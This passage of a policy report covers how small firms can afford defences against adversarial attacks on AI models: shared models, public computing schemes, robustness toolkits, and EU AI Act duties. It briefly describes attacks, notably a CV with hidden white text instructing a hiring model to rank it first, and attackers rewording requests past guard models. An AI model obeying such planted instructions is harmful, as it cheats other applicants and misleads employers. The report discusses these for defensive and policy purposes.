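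If each lender has to spend $500 fitting the model to its own application form, the number of lenders needed rises from 55 to 120. If each has to spend more than $920, no number of lenders is enough. Sharing suits image classifiers better than credit models because everyday photographs vary much less between firms than loan applications do.

A bank that has trained a robust model for its own use could publish it for almost nothing, but that would help its competitors. Attackers can also sometimes reconstruct training data from a model, a risk a bank can hardly take. A company can instead charge for access, as suppliers of hosted language models do. The fees pay for the work but exclude some users. At a price of $1,000, the lender that would save $920 doesn't buy, although serving it would cost the supplier very little.

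### Public computing

The US National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) offers researchers free computing, data and models. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in 2024, and by 2026 had 13 other federal agencies and 28 outside organisations as partners. Companies donate much of what it offers. Nvidia promised $30 million, mostly in computing, and Microsoft promised $20 million in credits. *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent* (2026), from the research-funding website Granted, reports that in September 2026 NSF committed $35 million over five years to an operations centre led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. A bill to establish NAIRR in law had not passed by September 2025, according to Tech Brew (2025).

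NSF reports that the pilot has supported over 800 research projects, but that total does not show how many belonged to small firms. Probably few did, because the pilot's call, as reproduced by Granted, is open to start-ups and small businesses only if they have federal grants. Few small lenders would qualify. NSF promises easier routes for small businesses in the next phase.

Security is one of NAIRR's stated aims, and one of the five projects described in NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* concerns it. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used NAIRR's computers to test whether an attacker could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code. They found a new way to attack such assistants, which is useful to know but does not give a small firm a defence.

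The EU's programme is more open to small firms. *AI Factories*, a page from the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU, lists 19 "factories" (supercomputing centres with support staff) and 13 smaller "antennas". Start-ups and small and medium-sized firms use them for free. At LUMI, the Finnish centre, free use covers AI firms of that size, while other industrial users pay. Beginners can get a small trial allocation within two working days. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* describes a larger allocation, approved in four days, for firms that already know how to use a supercomputer.

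The UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR) consists of the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol and, since October 2026, Zenith in Cambridge. The government's guide, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, describes a Rapid Access route for small and medium-sized firms. *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, from the UK's research-funding agency, UKRI, describes a Gateway route that is also open to universities. In 2026, the government also tried paying commercial cloud companies for computing, which it explains in *Cloud access call* (2026). The table values the GPU-hours at the median H100 price used earlier.

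| Route | Open to | Most it offers | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Fast Lane | Small and medium-sized firms, start-ups | 50,000 GPU-hours in three months | $169,500 |
| UK Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized firms | 20,000 GPU-hours in three months | $67,800 |
| UK Gateway | Universities, firms and other organisations | 10,000 GPU-hours in three months | $33,900 |
| UK cloud pilot | Small and medium-sized firms | Cloud computing | £400,000 |

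Ten-step PGD training of a billion-parameter model takes about 19,400 GPU-hours by the earlier estimate. One Rapid Access award would just cover that, and a Fast Lane award would cover two such runs. These programmes can therefore remove the computing barrier for models of this size, the one case where it is serious. They make little difference to a firm with a common image classifier, because computing for a robust version costs about $120, probably less than the staff time needed to apply.

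The UK routes also have conditions that make them poorly suited to defending models. Rapid Access supports products that are not yet on the market, so a firm could not use it to retrain a live fraud model every quarter. Gateway lists "algorithms that are resistant to adversarial attacks" among its suggested topics, but its assessors look for novelty, which a firm using a published defence cannot show.

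The computing is also not entirely free for a firm. On the Gateway route, it can make up at most 70% of a small firm's costs for a feasibility study or industrial research, and 45% for experimental development. To use the full $33,900 of computing, a small firm would have to put in about $14,500 of its own for a feasibility study or industrial research, or $41,400 for experimental development. A large firm would have to put in at least $33,900 or $101,700 respectively.

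### Who has used it

European firms want this kind of help. FFplus, an EU programme that pays small firms to try supercomputing, received 250 proposals for one call in less than 24 hours, according to CESGA, a Spanish supercomputing centre. The call had a budget of about €4 million (Wood, 2025, *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*), and each project could receive up to €300,000, according to EuroCC Greece. If every winner received the maximum, about one proposal in 19 would succeed. The call was for generative AI, so the number of proposals shows that small firms want to build things with AI but doesn't show whether they want to protect them.

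It is much harder to find out what small firms have received. Wood counts 2,334 projects on the EU's supercomputers since 2021 but does not break them down by organisation size or purpose. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts total investment in supercomputers and AI factories at around €10 billion for 2021 to 2027, and lists finance and cybersecurity among the sectors they serve. Neither source gives a figure for work on robust models. A funding call reproduced by EU Funding Assistance still asks applicants to identify common measures of the factories' impact.

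In *The European Union's AI Factories*, Lemke and Schneider (2025) examined the first 13 factories and concluded that they suit research better than business. Universities and research institutes dominate the partnerships, and a firm cannot buy extra capacity at short notice as it can from a cloud company. They expect the factories to help businesses mainly with tasks like building prototypes and fine-tuning models. Making an existing classifier robust is that kind of task, so their criticism applies less to robustness work than to the EU's larger ambitions.

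Measuring the effect on security would take little extra work. EuroHPC JU already requires users to submit a report when their allocation ends, and could ask them to include their model's clean and robust accuracy. The UK cloud pilot offers a better opportunity. It planned about 20 awards, with a ballot among eligible firms if there were far too many applicants, and it expects unsuccessful applicants to take part in the evaluation. If the government held the ballot, it could compare the winners' models with the losers', because chance alone would have decided which of these firms received awards.

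### Free software for attacks and tests

A firm with enough computing power still needs code that generates attacks correctly. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which IBM released in 2018 and handed to the Linux Foundation in 2020, contains ready-made attacks and defences. It covers adversarial examples, poisoning and model theft. It works with gradient-boosted trees as well as neural networks, so a lender that uses such trees could use it.

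DARPA, the US military's research agency, helped pay for the toolbox through GARD, a programme on defending machine learning that began in 2019 and wound down in 2024. GARD also produced Armory, a platform for running the same attacks against many defences. DARPA also offers NAIRR's users free robustness tools. Such tools need constant upkeep because the machine-learning software they depend on keeps changing. After a research grant ends, that work falls to companies and volunteers.

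Dioptra, a publicly funded tool from NIST, lets users run a chosen attack on a model, with or without a defence, and records the settings so that others can repeat the test. When NIST released a new version in 2024, it named small and medium-sized businesses among the intended users. NIST's free taxonomy of attacks can help these businesses decide what to test.

These tools reduce the cost of testing and the skill it requires, because nobody has to program PGD from scratch. They don't replace the expert who designs an adaptive attack against an unusual defence. There is also little evidence that ordinary firms use them, and none of the practitioners in Mink and colleagues' study knew of a ready-made defence. A government could probably achieve more by getting such tools into the software that developers already use than by paying for another toolkit.

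### Free models

*RobustBench* offers many of the trained models on its leaderboard as free downloads, so its users avoid the computing and data costs of training. Academics run the collection, and the teams that trained the models paid for the computing. Its users are mostly researchers comparing methods. The models recognise the classes in public datasets, so a firm that wanted to use one to sort its own products would have to fine-tune it and test it again.

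Robust Open Online Safety Tools (ROOST) is a non-profit that offers free safety software to online platforms. It started in February 2025 with more than $27 million for its first four years, and its founding partners include Google, OpenAI, Discord and Roblox. ROOST worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight guard model that classifies text according to a policy the user writes. A small forum can therefore change its rules without collecting training data or hiring someone to retrain a classifier.

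ROOST's tools help platforms find abuse, such as images of child abuse. The "robust" in its name has little to do with adversarial examples, and the tools would not detect a false income on a loan application. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard is free to download, but it has about 120 billion parameters, so a small firm would pay far more to run it than it saved by getting it free. Still, ROOST shows that large companies will pay for a shared defence when they need it themselves and gain nothing from keeping it secret.

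### Research that rewards attacks

Universities produce many of the defences that others share, so their incentives affect what small firms can download. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, collected the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 about attacks and 518 about defences, a ratio of 1.24 to one. In another 15 surveys, the ratio averaged 2.15. Attack papers outnumbered defence papers by more than two to one at security conferences, while the numbers were nearly equal at AI conferences.

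Zhang attributes the imbalance to different standards of proof. An attack paper only has to break one version of one model, perhaps under favourable conditions, while a defence paper has to show that its method holds up across models, datasets and attackers who adapt, without making the model slower or less accurate. Later researchers may still break the defence. Universities are also badly placed to do the engineering needed to turn a defence into a working product, and companies that have done it often keep the result private.

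The overall ratio of attack papers to defence papers depends heavily on which reviews Zhang chose. One review of black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers and only five defence papers. If a paper is counted each time a review cites it, leaving out this review lowers the ratio from 1.40 to 1.10. Leaving out a review of certified robustness instead, one that cites 162 defence papers and 19 attack papers, raises it to 1.92. The difference between the two kinds of conference also depends on these reviews. None of the figures shows what the right balance would be.

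Zhang calls in general terms for more realistic testing of defences, clearer routes from research to use, and more institutional support, but leaves the design of specific remedies to later work. Zhang also takes seriously the view that the real shortage is of defences that organisations can use. That view is probably right for small firms, since practitioners told Mink and colleagues that they lacked the time even to read the research. A funder that agreed could pay a team to maintain one good defence for five years instead of paying for five new ones.

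### Attackers who have the model too

Anyone can download a published model, so an attacker can test attacks on a private copy with no query limit and no monitoring. Security researchers did this to the antivirus product Cylance. An attacker can also download a free guard model and reword a request until the guard lets it through.

One reply is that the published scores already allow for this. AutoAttack includes white-box attacks, so a robust accuracy of 70% was measured against an attacker with a full copy of the model. Publishing the model should not reduce that figure much unless someone invents a better attack. Secrecy also protects a model less than it seems to, since Cartella and colleagues were able to build a substitute for a fraud model they could not see.

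Even so, some figures suggest that an ordinary model kept secret can be about as safe as a robust one that the attacker has a copy of. By the leaderboard averages given earlier, a white-box attack spoils about 39% of a robust CIFAR-10 model's correct answers. In the tests that Raff and colleagues cite, which used other models and data, attackers with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time. A firm can get some of the benefit of both secrecy and robustness by fine-tuning a published robust model and keeping its own version private. Attacks prepared on the original may still work on the private version, so the firm would need to test for that.

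Someone could also tamper with a shared model before others download it. The R Street Institute, a US think tank, warns that hostile states may exploit contributions to open-source AI. A digital signature shows that nobody has changed the file since its publisher signed it, but it can't show that the publisher was honest or careful.

### One flaw in many copies

Suppose 1,000 lenders each have their own model, and each model has a 1% chance every year of being defeated by a new attack. About ten lenders are hit in a typical year, and almost never more than 25. If they all use the same model, with the same 1% chance, the average is still ten a year, but all 1,000 are hit together in one year out of 100 on average, and none are hit in the other 99.

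The chance would probably rise above 1%, because a shared model is a more attractive target. An attack that costs $50,000 to develop and earns $1,000 from each lender is profitable only if it works on more than 50 lenders, so nobody would develop it for a single small one.

A shared model needs only one repair, and its many users may notice a problem sooner than a single user would. The single repair helps most with a hosted model, which the supplier can fix for everyone at once. Users of a downloaded model have to install the new version themselves, and the small firms that most need a free model may be the slowest to do so. Using separate models doesn't remove the risk that one attack will affect many organisations, because some attacks, like those that Dziemian and colleagues found, work on several families of models.

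### Computing without staff

Free computing does not help a firm that has nobody to use it, and the practitioners in Mink and colleagues' study worried about paying for specialists, not processors. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Built for Purpose?* makes a similar point about AI in general. It recommends that the still larger "gigafactories" the EU is planning offer ready-made software, help with getting started, and continuing support, as well as computing power.

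The programmes have begun to provide expert help. In the UK cloud pilot, the publicly funded Hartree Centre provides software engineers to projects that need them. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center moved its start-up programme from a pilot into full operation in October 2026, with technical mentoring and training alongside the computing (Rojas, 2026, *Barcelona supercomputer opens AI tools to Spanish startups*). Firms on the EU's Fast Lane get expert support from the factory they choose.

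This help answers only part of the objection. An engineer who can make code run well on a supercomputer may never have attacked a model, and none of these programmes promises a specialist in adversarial examples. Firms also have to apply, and a firm that has never heard of adversarial training will not ask for computing to do it.

A shared team of testers might help small firms more than public computing would. The UK cloud pilot could spend up to £8 million on about 20 projects. At £80 an hour, the same money would pay for experts to spend 40 hours on each of 2,500 firms, attacking its models and explaining what went wrong. Most of those firms would learn for the first time whether they had a problem. Some would need only a payslip check or a stricter rule to solve it, and those that needed robust training could then apply for public computing.

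## Legal duties and relief for small firms

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires companies to protect some AI systems against attack, including by adversarial examples. The law could narrow the protection gap by making small firms defend their models, but it could also add another fixed cost that large firms absorb more easily. For that reason the EU gives small firms some relief, and in July 2026 it extended the relief and postponed the strictest duties.

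### Duties under the AI Act

The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which could seriously harm people's safety or rights. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. A lender's credit model is therefore high-risk, but the Act makes an exception for models that detect financial fraud.

Most duties fall on the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, then sells it or uses it under its own name. A deployer only uses the system. Both definitions appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law. A lender that trains its own credit model is both provider and deployer, while one that buys a ready-made system is normally just a deployer. A small lender therefore has a legal reason to buy a model instead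 of building one.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In the Act, robustness mainly means coping with errors and faults, while deliberate attacks, including adversarial examples, come under cybersecurity. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly distinguishes adversarial causes of wrong outputs from natural ones, such as a change in the data.

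According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must take measures against adversarial examples and poisoned training data "where appropriate". The article does not require adversarial training or set a minimum robust accuracy. A lender could argue that checking payslips is an appropriate measure, and may well be right. A small firm can therefore choose a cheap defence, but it still needs someone who can judge whether that defence is good enough.

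*Article 55*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's unofficial copy, requires suppliers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them with attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs belongs in this group. That much computing costs about $56 million at the speed and median price used earlier, so small organisations are very unlikely to face these duties.

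The tests are meant to find large-scale dangers, for example to public health or safety, rather than problems such as a job applicant tricking a hiring tool. A small firm that rents the model benefits only if the supplier's tests or safeguards also happen to cover the attacks the firm faces.

Article 25 deals with that problem by making suppliers help the firms that build on their products. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Developers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose model, so a lender that uses a free robustness toolkit cannot demand help from its developers.

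### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act and took effect on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the high-risk duties were due to start. The table shows the dates that now apply.

| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Article 55, for the most capable general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025 |
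| Article 62, on help for small firms | Since 2 August 2026 |
| National regulatory sandboxes | Must be running by 2 August 2027 |
| Articles 15 and 25, for listed uses such as hiring and credit | From 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 15 and 25, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026, a small firm that sells a hiring tool therefore has a right to advice about duties that don't yet apply to it. Article 25 doesn't yet require its supplier to help it either.

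The EU postponed the duties partly because the technical standards that explain how to comply were late. The European Commission had proposed linking the start date to the availability of standards or other support, but the final law has fixed dates, so firms could reach the new deadline with no standard to follow. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only given itself more time.

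The delay also creates a loophole. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A firm that launched a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties by leaving its design largely unchanged. The Omnibus does not settle whether robust retraining counts as a significant change. If retraining does count, the exemption would discourage the firm from improving its defences.

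The relief also covers firms much larger than those with 10 to 49 employees. It applies to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), which the EU defines as firms with fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. The Omnibus extends the relief to small mid-caps, which are too large to be SMEs but have fewer than 750 employees and stay within higher financial limits.

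| Relief | Before the Omnibus | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified technical documentation | SMEs | SMEs and small mid-caps |
| Simplified quality management | Firms with fewer than ten employees | SMEs without partner or linked companies |
| Priority in national sandboxes | SMEs | SMEs |
| Priority in an EU-level sandbox, if the EU creates one | None | SMEs and small mid-caps |
| Lower cap on fines | SMEs | SMEs, and small mid-caps except for banned uses of AI |

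In a regulatory sandbox, a firm develops and tests a system under an authority's supervision before selling it. The European Commission's *Article 62* page also lists training, a channel for questions and lower fees for outside assessments. The lower fees do not help a firm that sells a hiring tool, because providers of such tools assess their own systems. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor.

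None of this exempts a small firm from Article 15. The simplified documentation must still show that the system complies, and the Omnibus allows simpler quality management "without affecting the level of protection". ACT, a trade association, had called the original duties disproportionate for small companies. Its *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026) welcomes several of the changes but says that gaps remain.

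### What compliance costs

*EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commission estimated a cost of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. A Korean article on the delayed rules (Song, 2026) gives about €29,300 per system per year. That figure matches the total in a 2021 study for the Commission by Renda and colleagues, which breaks the cost down by requirement.

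| Requirement | Cost per system per year |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

Documents and information for users, which are mostly paperwork, make up 27% of the total. Accuracy and robustness make up 37%, but that includes ordinary testing, so defence against attacks accounts for a smaller share. The study assumed a system that costs about €170,000 to develop, and it came out before the Act was finalised. It probably overstates the extra cost for firms that already test and document their models.

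The table does not include the largest cost, which is a quality management system. Renda and colleagues estimated that a company without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to run it. Most of that money would go to procedures and records, which do not themselves stop an attack.

These estimates are the same for firms of any size, so the burden is heavier for small firms. Suppose one company has 30 employees and a turnover of €4 million, another has 3,000 employees and a turnover of €400 million, and each sells one high-risk system. The €29,277 is 0.7% of the small company's turnover and 0.007% of the large one's. A new quality management system would cost the small company another 5% to 8% of a year's turnover, although the large one probably has such a system already.

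The simplified rules on quality management could save small firms far more than the simplified documentation. If the new form halved the cost of documents and record-keeping, a small firm would save about €2,200 a year. Halving the set-up cost of quality management would save it between €96,500 and €165,000. The Commission still has to write guidelines on which parts of quality management firms may simplify, so the actual saving is unknown.

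### A small firm with a hiring tool

Suppose the company with 30 employees sells software that ranks job applications, using a language model rented from a large supplier. An applicant hides white text in a CV, telling the model to rank that CV first. The table shows who must do what once the high-risk duties start in December 2027.

| Organisation | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Model supplier | Document the model and agree in writing how to help the firm comply; if Article 55 applies, also test for systemic risks |
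| The 30-person firm | Manage risks, defend the tool against attacks, keep documentation and a quality management system, assess and register the tool, and monitor it after sale |
| Employer that buys the tool | Follow the instructions, have competent staff oversee the tool, keep its logs and tell applicants about it |

The firm cannot retrain a model it only rents, so it has to defend the tool in other ways, such as removing hidden text from CVs before the model reads them and having a person look at the top-ranked applications. It should also pay someone to attack the tool. At the rate used earlier, 40 hours of an expert's time would cost $4,000, well within the study's €10,733 for accuracy and robustness.

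The firm also needs to know what its supplier has tested. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, suggests that suppliers may need to share their test procedures, known vulnerabilities, safeguards and security updates. Attackers could use some of this information, so Schnurr proposes that suppliers might give the most sensitive parts only to a regulator or a trusted third party. The firm would then learn that someone had checked the model but not exactly what they had found.

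If the firm rents the model through a cloud company, it may have no contract with the developer. Schnurr recommends passing information through existing contracts, from the developer to the cloud company and then to the firm. Otherwise the 30-person firm would have to identify every company behind its product and negotiate with each one.

A supplier may also try to avoid the duty by ruling out high-risk uses in its terms. Schnurr thinks suppliers should be able to do this, provided they don't knowingly accept such uses in practice. The think tank that published this proposal received support or input for the series from several members, including Apple and Microsoft. If every large supplier ruled out high-risk uses, a small firm would have to develop or host its own model for them, which would cost far more than compliance.

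An employer can take on the provider's duties by accident. It normally becomes a provider if it puts its own name on the hiring tool, unless a contract allocates the duties differently. The same normally happens if it starts using a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants. A shop with ten employees could therefore acquire all the duties of a high-risk provider without developing anything. If it bought a tool made for hiring instead, most of those duties would stay with the seller.

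### The UK's voluntary code

The UK chose a voluntary approach. In January 2025, DSIT published the *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which has 13 principles covering an AI system from design to disposal. ETSI, a European standards body, used the code as the basis for a technical specification later that year and then for a European standard, EN 304 223.

The code divides responsibilities between developers, who create or adapt a model or system, and system operators, who deploy it. Both should assess threats specific to AI and design systems that can withstand adversarial attacks. Developers should test a system before release and share the findings, and operators should test it again before deployment. The hiring firm would count as a developer, and probably also as an operator if it ran the tool for its customers.

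The code applies the same principles to small and large organisations. A companion guide explains how to apply them through examples, including a small organisation that develops a language model. This may help a firm that wants to do the work but does not know where to start. The code does not reduce the cost of the work, but a firm that cannot afford part of it faces no fine.

Nearly half of the practitioners whom Mink and colleagues interviewed had never heard of attacks on models, and people like them have no reason to look for a voluntary code. Large customers could spread the code by requiring it in their contracts, but small suppliers would then face something close to a legal duty, enforced by the customer. Following the ETSI standard does not by itself prove compliance with Article 15.

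### Who should bear the duty

Under equal duties, the 30-person firm and the large company would do the same work and keep the same records. Applicants would have the same legal protection whichever tool an employer bought. As a share of turnover, the cost would be about 100 times as large for the small firm, and some small firms would probably leave the market. Others might produce the required records but lack the skill to test properly. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance checklist, includes a question on whether a provider has completed and recorded its robustness tests. A firm can answer yes after using a weak attack that makes its model look safe.

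Lighter duties for small firms would reduce those costs, but a provider's size is a poor measure of the harm it can do. A firm with 30 employees that ranks a million job applicants a year for large employers could do more harm than a company with 3,000 whose hiring tool is hardly used. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes adjusting requirements, including those on robustness and cybersecurity, to the severity and uncertainty of the risk. Duties would then depend more on how many people a system affects than on how many the provider employs.

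The AI law that Colorado passed in 2024 exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees from some duties, such as carrying out an impact assessment, but only if they did not train the system on their own data and used it as its developer intended. The law was mainly about discrimination, but its approach would also suit security. It would give relief to a small employer that used a bought hiring tool unchanged, but not to the small firm that built the tool.

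Duties on suppliers would avoid a lot of repeated work. If 1,000 small firms each paid $4,000 for tests, they would spend $4 million in total. A single supplier test on the scale of the one by Cunningham and colleagues would cost about $174,000, or $174 per firm.

But the supplier cannot test everything. It does not know how the hiring firm reads CVs or whether a person checks the results, and either may be where the weakness is. Schnurr also warns that suppliers may refuse to serve providers of high-risk systems if they find the duty to share information uncertain or excessive. The Omnibus allows fines for breaching this duty, which gives suppliers more reason to comply, but also to refuse such customers.

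The duties are probably best divided according to what each party controls. The model supplier should test and repair the model, and the hiring firm should test how it uses the model. Both duties should apply whatever the organisation's size, because an applicant who loses a job to a cheat is no better off if the hiring tool came from a small firm. Articles 15 and 25 come fairly close to this, except that suppliers might rule out high-risk uses.

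Relief that reduces a small firm's costs may leave its customers less protected. The EU says it has simplified the records without lowering the required level of protection. This answers the concern where a record does nothing for security. But authorities and customers often rely on records to find out whether a defence exists, so they could miss a weak defence if the simplified form leaves out how a provider tested its tool.

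The lower cap on fines is harder to defend. For a breach of Article 15, a large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For an SME the limit is whichever is lower, so the company with a turnover of €4 million could pay at most €120,000. If it had a 5% chance each year of being caught and paying the maximum, it would expect to lose €6,000 a year. That is less than the estimated €10,733 for accuracy and robustness, so a small firm that considered only fines would skip the work. At the same odds, a large company with a €15 million cap would expect to lose €750,000 a year.

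As well as fining a company, authorities can order it to withdraw a system from the market, which could ruin a firm that sells only one product. A €15 million fine would ruin it too, and the threat might stop small firms from entering the market. Employers would then have fewer tools to choose from, and the remaining ones would not necessarily be safer.

Governments could instead help small firms meet the full duty. Besides giving legal advice, sandboxes could have experts attack a firm's system to find weaknesses. They would be most useful if they opened well before December 2027. These free tests would protect applicants better than a lower cap on fines, and firms would still be responsible for fixing what the testers found.
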